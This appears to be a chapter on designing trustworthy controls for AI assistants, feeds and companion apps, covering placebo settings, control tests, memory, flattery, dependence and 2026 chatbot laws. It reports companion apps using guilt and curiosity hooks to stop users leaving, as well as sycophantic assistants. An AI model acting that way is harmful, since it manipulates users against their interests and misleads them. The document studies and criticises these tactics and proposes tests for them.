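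Many users don't know that they can correct recommendations. In a survey of 300 American adults by Liu and colleagues, 44% did not know that the "Not interested" button existed. Of those who did, 83% had used it against unwanted recommendations, which is less than half of everyone surveyed. Making the button easier to reach would probably help. Mozilla's volunteers gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos when they had a one-click button and 37 times when they didn't. That difference could have been due to chance, because a few people gave so much of the feedback. When the heaviest users were excluded, the rates were 50 with the button and 23 without it, and the difference was statistically reliable.

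TikTok's feed depends heavily on what people watch, so a user can accidentally cancel her own feedback through her viewing. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested this by giving copies of automated accounts the same viewing history. Some copies then skipped videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, while others marked them "Not interested". Both methods reduced the number of videos on the topic, and the button usually worked better. But TikTok puts it in the Share menu or behind a long press, where many users may not find it.

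After 200 videos, some accounts stopped objecting to the topic and began watching it again. In many of them, the topic dominated the feed again. This happened more often with cooking and fitness than with betting.

A feed that lets later behaviour override an earlier request suits a cook who has changed her mind, but it also lets one weak evening undo the request of someone trying to stop gambling. The feed should therefore offer two controls: a preference that later behaviour can change, and a block that stays until the user removes it. An email assistant needs the same distinction. It can learn from a user's edits that she now prefers a friendlier tone, but one email she sends to a former client should not cancel her instruction never to contact him automatically.

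Most tools for controlling feeds only remove content, according to *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026). Some newer tools let people describe the feed they want, and tens of thousands of custom feeds are now available. Stating a preference in advance saves people from rejecting unwanted items one at a time.

### Settings that satisfy users without working

Users can like having a control even if it doesn't work. In *The illusion of control*, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people settings for a social media feed. Some settings worked, and others had random effects. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a setting, whether or not it worked. When the results did not match their expectations, they often blamed themselves. A company that relies on satisfaction scores or complaints could therefore miss a broken control.

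A later experiment, also involving Kristen Vaccaro, found a much smaller effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 Americans browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had a fake slider that shuffled them, and the rest had none. The sliders raised satisfaction by at most about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about one point in the 2018 study.

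One possible reason is that the earlier feed displayed only ten posts at a time, so moving even the fake slider helped people by bringing up new posts. In the newer experiment, people could scroll to see more. Only about 30% of those with a slider used it, and the small gain in satisfaction appeared only among them.

Other research suggests that people are harder to fool than the 2018 result implied. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it improved their chances. Fake controls are therefore a weak way to please users, as well as a dishonest one. But Hsu and colleagues also found that the working slider did not make users feel noticeably more in control than the fake one.

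### A short test for whether a control is real

To find out whether a control works, a team has to use it and then measure whether the system's behaviour changes:

1. **Write down what users expect.** Ask a few of them what the control should change, in which parts of the product and for how long.
2. **Set up two identical test accounts.** Use the control in one and leave the other alone.
3. **Give both the same inputs.** Count how often the unwanted behaviour occurs in each.
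4. **Repeat the count later.** Do it after a week, on another device, after a model update, and after the user does something that might cancel the control.

The result is the share of unwanted behaviour that the control prevents:

1 − (rate with the control ÷ rate without it)

Suppose the user tells the email assistant to stop drafting replies to suppliers. The team sends 100 supplier emails to each of two test mailboxes, one with this instruction and one without. The assistant drafts 80 replies without the instruction and eight with it, so the control prevents 1 − 8 ÷ 80 = 90% of the unwanted drafts. The team should also send both mailboxes some client emails, because a control that stopped all drafts would score 100% on supplier emails alone.

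Whether a 90% success rate is good enough depends on what users are told the control will do. An occasional unwanted draft is a small nuisance, but a single failure is too many if the setting reads "Never send prices outside the company". To test an undo button, the team can compare the mailbox, calendar and contacts before the action and after the undo to find anything the button failed to restore.

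Results also vary by chance, so a test with only one pair of accounts may give a misleading result. Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiment five times for each topic. A team with real users can follow Mozilla and include a group whose button does nothing, but it should get the users' consent first and never do this with a safety control.

### Repairing a failure

Even if every control works, some wrong emails will reach clients. The user then has to find out what happened, limit the damage and decide how much to rely on the assistant after that.

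The assistant can share the work of correcting a mistake. In a study of misunderstandings by Foosherian and colleagues, cited by Zhu and colleagues, people most liked it when they and the agent both learned to adapt to each other's phrasing, and least liked having to do all the adapting themselves. If a wrong delivery date has gone out, a fair division is for the assistant to stop any related messages, find out who received the date and draft a correction, while the user confirms the right date and decides what to tell the client.

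An explanation and an apology seem to do different jobs. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment by Kox and colleagues in which explanations helped people recover their understanding and expressions of regret helped them recover emotionally. The combination worked best. After a mistake, the assistant could write:

"I told Anna the delivery was on Thursday, but it is on Friday. I used her first email and missed the later one. I'm sorry. Here is a correction for you to check."

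The perceived cause of a failure also affects how well an apology works. In research by Liu and Cao that Zhu and colleagues also cite, an apology from an AI agent could work better than one from a person when people blamed a technical or outside cause. The AI's apology worked less well when the fault appeared to be internal or human. If a team blames every mistake on a "technical problem" to make its apologies more effective, users who believe it may look for the wrong danger next time. The explanation should come from the software's record rather than the model's own account.

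This evidence is seriously limited because it concerns trust, and winning back trust is useful only if the system deserves it. If the assistant gets 10% of dates wrong before and after it apologises, a reassured user may check less and send more errors. OpenClaw's apology to Summer Yue, for example, came without a reliable new safeguard. Much of the research on repair also predates agents built on language models, which can apologise fluently for anything.

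The severity of the failure should determine the response. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Daronnat in which people lost less trust when an agent failed to act than when it did something wrong. If the assistant fails to draft a reply, a brief notice and a "Try again" button are enough. If it has sent a client the wrong date, the team should also prevent the same mistake from recurring, for example by having the software block any draft whose thread contains two delivery dates until the user picks one. The team can then rerun the old thread to check that the block works before telling the user that the problem is fixed.

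## Designing for long-term use: memory, personality and dependence

An assistant that works well in its first week can still cause trouble over the following months. It may act on an outdated memory, make new kinds of mistakes after an update, or agree with the user so readily that she stops asking anyone else. Short tests rarely reveal these problems, and a team that measures engagement may count some of them as successes.

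Current products do badly at supporting long-term use, judging by a trial in which Zhu and colleagues rated nine agents on a scale from −2 to +2. The ratings are rough, but the agents averaged −1.22 for preventing unhealthy dependency, which is well below neutral and the lowest score the researchers single out. The agents also averaged −0.67 for making clear what relationship they offer and −0.50 for remembering the user's goals and values.

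### Memory that users can see and edit

A wrong memory can do more harm than a single wrong draft because it can affect every draft that follows. Suppose the email assistant infers from one polite message that Anna, a client, doesn't mind late deliveries. It may then mention delays to her casually for months, and the user can't correct the memory without knowing it exists.

Visible memory is a page that lists what the assistant has stored. Each entry should show where it came from and what it affects, with buttons to edit or delete it. An entry might read "Keep replies to Anna short. From your edits on 3 and 10 November. Used only in emails to Anna." If it read only "Prefers short emails", the user couldn't tell that the assistant had generalised from Anna to everybody.

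Stored preferences also go out of date. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Newman and colleagues in which people's stated preferences drifted over time and often differed from what they did later in the session. The assistant could propose a change ("Your replies to Anna have been longer lately. Update this?") instead of silently rewriting the entry. Zhu and colleagues also cite a study by Saveur and colleagues in which users could tell when an agent stored their values as well as their actions. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that an editable memory page leads to fewer mistakes.

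Deleting a memory entry may not stop the assistant from using the fact, because it may have copied the fact into a summary or may learn it again from the same old emails. The team can check this with the same test of two identical accounts, deleting an entry in one and comparing the drafts that follow. If both accounts still produce short replies to Anna, the deletion removed the entry from the list without changing how the assistant writes.

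### Why predictable errors can be easier to live with

An example shows when Zhu and colleagues' advice to put consistency ahead of accuracy makes sense. Suppose one assistant gets 10 dates wrong in every 100 drafts, always in threads that mention two dates, which make up 20 of the 100. Another gets only five wrong, but they could be in any of the drafts. The user has time to check 20 drafts and catches every error in the ones she checks.

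| | 10 predictable errors | 5 random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts sent if she checks the threads with two dates | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong drafts sent if she checks 20 drafts at random | 8 | 4 |

The less accurate assistant is safer for users who know where it fails, but twice as harmful for those who don't. Across all users, it lets fewer errors through only if more than half of them know its failure pattern.

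The main evidence Zhu and colleagues cite comes from a computer game. In *Impact of Agent Reliability and Predictability on Trust*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2020) had 30 people defend cities from falling missiles. An agent aimed the gun, and the player could correct its aim at any time and decided when to fire. Some agents tended to miss in one direction, such as above and to the right, while others missed in random directions. The score in the table combines the share of missiles destroyed with the share of shots that hit, with 1 being perfect.

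| Agent | Trust, out of 11 | Score | Seconds spent correcting the aim, per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, consistent direction | 7.8 | 0.68 | 5 |
| More accurate, random direction | 6.3 | 0.60 | 11 |
| Less accurate, consistent direction | 2.2 | 0.54 | 24 |
| Less accurate, random direction | 2.2 | 0.51 | 28 |

Of the two more accurate agents, the predictable one clearly helped players more. Predictability didn't make up for inaccuracy, though. Players scored 0.60 with no agent and lower with either of the less accurate ones.

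The experiment therefore supports the rule that predictable errors are better than equally common random ones, which is narrower than the rule Zhu and colleagues draw from it. Where the table compares accuracy with consistency, players scored higher with the accurate but random agent (0.60) than with the inaccurate but consistent one (0.54). That comparison is imperfect because the inaccurate agent's aim also varied a lot at random and because the gap in accuracy was large.

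Players also saw every miss immediately, but a user may learn about a wrong date only when a client complains, so she could take months to discover the pattern. The team can warn her with a note beside the relevant drafts, such as "This thread mentions two dates. Please check."

### Notices of changed behaviour

An update can reduce errors and still do harm for a while, because people keep checking where the old model failed. If the team replaced the predictable assistant in the example with the random one, wrong drafts would fall from 10 in 100 to five. But an experienced user who kept checking only the 20 threads with two dates would go from sending no wrong dates to sending four.

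A notice such as "Now smarter and faster" satisfies Microsoft's Guideline 18, on notifying users about changes, but gives users nothing to act on. A useful notice identifies the affected task and what users should do differently: "I now make fewer mistakes with dates, but the remaining ones can appear in any thread. Please check the date in every draft." The notice should appear beside the first draft it applies to, since few people read release notes.

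Users of a companion app may value its personality more than its accuracy. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) notes that when the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users reported reactions resembling grief. Advance notice can't prevent such reactions, but it would give users time to prepare.

Complete consistency also has a drawback. Xu and colleagues, cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that agents that followed a more structured protocol were more useful but less likeable over repeated interactions.

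### How human the assistant should seem

A team has to choose a name, a voice and a manner for its assistant, and how human it should seem can depend on the task. In the studies that Zhu and colleagues cite, several users of agents for focus and productivity thought a human appearance unnecessary, but realism was highly desirable in an agent for teenagers with autism, who need practice that resembles a real conversation.

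Human-like traits can also make an AI product more appealing without improving its results. McKee and colleagues found that warmth made agents more desirable as teammates, even though competence better predicted how well the task went. A product team that chose between versions by asking people which they preferred would probably pick the warmer one. Al-Othmani and de Vries warn that strong human-like cues can blur the line between a person and a tool and increase the risk of overtrust.

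Giving an email assistant a face or a life story adds little. It can be polite and still make clear that it is a tool for handling mail. A companion app needs to state more explicitly, at the start, whether it offers friendship, practice or something closer to counselling, because users will confide different things in each case.

### Flattery

Flattery does the most harm when the user most needs to hear that she is wrong. If she asks whether a sharp reply to Anna is fair, an assistant that always agrees will say yes, and she may lose a client. She may also be slow to notice the mistake, since people in the 2025 experiment by Park and colleagues tended to trust flawed reasoning when they agreed with its conclusion.

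Warning users about flattery is a weak remedy, since Ibrahim and colleagues' warning banner lowered trust without reliably changing people's views. The team therefore has to change the model's behaviour. The team should also be careful about training on users' ratings, because De Freitas and colleagues cite research that traces flattery to training on people's preferences.

A simple test for flattery is to ask the assistant about the same draft twice, describing it once as the user's own and once as a colleague's. If the assistant judges the draft more kindly when it is described as the user's, it is flattering the user. The test set needs good drafts as well as bad ones, because otherwise an assistant that criticised everything would pass.

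### Does heavy use make people lonely or dependent?

The largest trial on this question found no harm from the features it tested, but found worse outcomes among heavy users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, about 11 per person per day. Some people typed, some used a neutral voice and some used an engaging voice. The researchers also varied whether people discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, the 2025 companion paper, describes these comparisons).

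None of these conditions significantly affected loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were assigned to.

The researchers assigned the voice and the topics at random, but not the amount of use, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, lonely people may have turned to the chatbot more, or both. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the results can't show how they would have fared without it. Four weeks may also be too short for some effects to appear. For designers, this means a less engaging voice is not a proven safeguard against dependence.

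de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, asked 119 software practitioners what would happen if they arrived at work one day and had no language model. Forty-five expected to be slower or less efficient, 35 expected little or no effect, and one would wait until the model came back.

Their tick-box answers were more alarming. For most of the ten questions on addiction-related behaviour, such as feeling restless without a model or failing to cut down, more than half of respondents chose "often" or "very often". Yet their comments rarely suggested loss of control. De Souza Santos and colleagues conclude that the use is habitual rather than compulsive. This seems reasonable, although people who have lost control of a habit may not describe it that way. The survey used new questions and did not aim to estimate how common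 these behaviours are.

Most respondents would not put a model's code into a live product without human review, but the more worrying finding for employers is that a clear majority said they frequently relied on models instead of coworkers or meetings. Someone who uses the email assistant this way may check every draft but not hear from the warehouse that Thursday's lorry has broken down.

Some measures of success even favor dependence. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) surveyed 382 students and classed 4.5% as dependent on AI. The students who used it most deliberately and critically got the lowest outcome scores. Hossain's explanation is that the scores came from questions about what students had achieved by using AI, so those who did more of the work themselves scored lower.

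### Companion apps that discourage leaving

Some designs get results by working against the user's interests. De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular companion apps respond when someone says goodbye. They sent the apps 1,200 farewells, each after a short chat in which another AI played the user. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?") or a hint of something the user would miss. The share ranged from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used manipulation.

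To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Participants could leave as soon as the companion replied or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| "Goodbye and take care…" | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?…" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?…" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
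| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?…" | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "\*Grabs you by the arm…\*" | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "…before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The "one more thing" message kept people writing by making them curious, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent in all five manipulative conditions. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. Among people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. The manipulative messages worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so their effect doesn't depend on a long relationship.

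The participants were paid, had set aside the time and chose from scripted farewells, so the effect could be smaller for someone in a hurry. The direction of the effect is hard to doubt, because it was the same in a second experiment with 1,160 people.

Suppose the makers of a companion app test the hook on 10,000 goodbyes and compare it with a plain farewell. The top two rows of the table scale up the results above. The other rows come from later experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. In one of those experiments, people rated an exchange they had read but not taken part in.

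| What the team would measure | Plain farewell | "One more thing" |
|---|---|---|
| Messages after the goodbye | 2,300 | 36,000 |
| Hours of use after the goodbye | 44 | 272 |
| Expected enjoyment of continuing, out of 100 | 58 | 57 |
| Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 | 46 | 43 |

A team that watched only these figures would release the hook to everyone, because messages and hours rise steeply, enjoyment hardly changes, and people seem no more likely to leave the app for good. The team would at least notice a problem with the cruder tactics, since the arm-grabbing message raised the intention to stop using the app to 74.

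Asking people whether the message was manipulative would have exposed the problem. When the researchers did this, people rated the hook significantly more manipulative than a neutral reply. A team can ask the same question, and it can treat extra time after a goodbye as a drawback. If a new version lengthens the time between a user saying goodbye and closing the window, someone should have to explain why.

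An email assistant is sometimes justified in messaging a user who is about to leave. If a client has just moved a delivery, the assistant should tell her before she closes her inbox. An honest notice gives her the news ("Anna has moved the delivery to Friday") instead of withholding it to get a reply, as a hook does.

### What the law now requires

Lawmakers have begun to regulate several of these patterns. The table covers the main rules as of early December 2026.

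| Rule | What it requires | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| New York's companion law | Tell users that the companion is not human, at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation | November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Tell users that a companion is an AI if they might be misled, and remind known minors of this at least every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break | January 2026 |
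| New York's S9051B | Keep 12 kinds of chatbot feature away from under-18s | 1 January 2027 |

The European Union delayed some parts of the Act but not this disclosure duty, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). Makers of generative systems that were already on the market had a grace period before they had to mark AI-generated content, but it ended on 2 December 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The email assistant's user knows that she is using an AI, but a client who receives automatic replies may not. The team should take legal advice about those replies and would be wise to label them anyway.

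In the United States, rules for companion chatbots vary by state. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists laws already in effect in New York, California and Hawaii, and nine more that take effect in 2027. The laws share several themes, including disclosure and protection for minors, but differ in which products they cover. California went further in September 2026 with bills that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

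New York's newest law, signed on 28 October 2026, goes well beyond requiring notices. It bars chatbots from pretending to be human with minors and requires providers to check users' ages (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The list of 12 features also includes "flattery or sycophancy", and Popular AI (2026), in *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, asks where ordinary encouragement becomes prohibited flattery. Running the two-draft test would help a team answer that question.

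The same law restricts simulated emotions and the reuse of things a child confided earlier, so it affects both personality and memory. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, argues that the law's definition can cover general-purpose assistants, and that every user will get the child's version until the provider establishes that they are an adult. He also describes the sponsor's concern about chatbots that simulate sadness to make young users feel guilty for leaving. That concern is well founded, but in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment the plea "I exist solely for you" kept people in the conversation for less than half as long as the cheerful "one more thing", so a rule against guilt alone would miss the most effective tactic.

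### Do reminders help?

Reminders are easy to justify. Heavy users in the OpenAI and MIT trial had worse outcomes, people easily lose track of time in long conversations, and a short notice imposes almost no burden. People are also entitled to know whether they are talking to a machine, whatever they do with that information.

The evidence that repeated reminders change behaviour is much weaker. If loneliness causes heavy use, interrupting the conversation won't remove the cause. Most companion users presumably know that they are talking to an AI, so they learn nothing new from the notice. Even a permanent banner had little effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, although it concerned flattery rather than time. A reminder every three hours comes far too late to counter a hook that works after five minutes.

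Reminders could hurt the people they are meant to protect. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI companions relieved loneliness because people felt heard. A reminder that no human is listening might take away that relief at a bad moment, such as when someone has just described a bereavement. This risk is plausible but has not been measured. It is still a good reason to test the wording and timing with vulnerable users, and to have a person review what the app shows during a crisis.

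A chatbot's reminder to take a break and its reminder that it is not human need separate tests. Where the law allows, a team could randomly assign adult users to see one, both or neither, then follow them for at least a month. The useful measures are whether users end the conversation soon after a reminder, how much they use the app over the following weeks, and whether they feel lonelier or more distressed. Counting how many people dismiss the reminder would tell the team little.

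The app can let users set their own time limits in advance, such as 30 minutes in the evening, so that its reminders follow their decision rather than the company's. When a user says goodbye, the app should say goodbye back.
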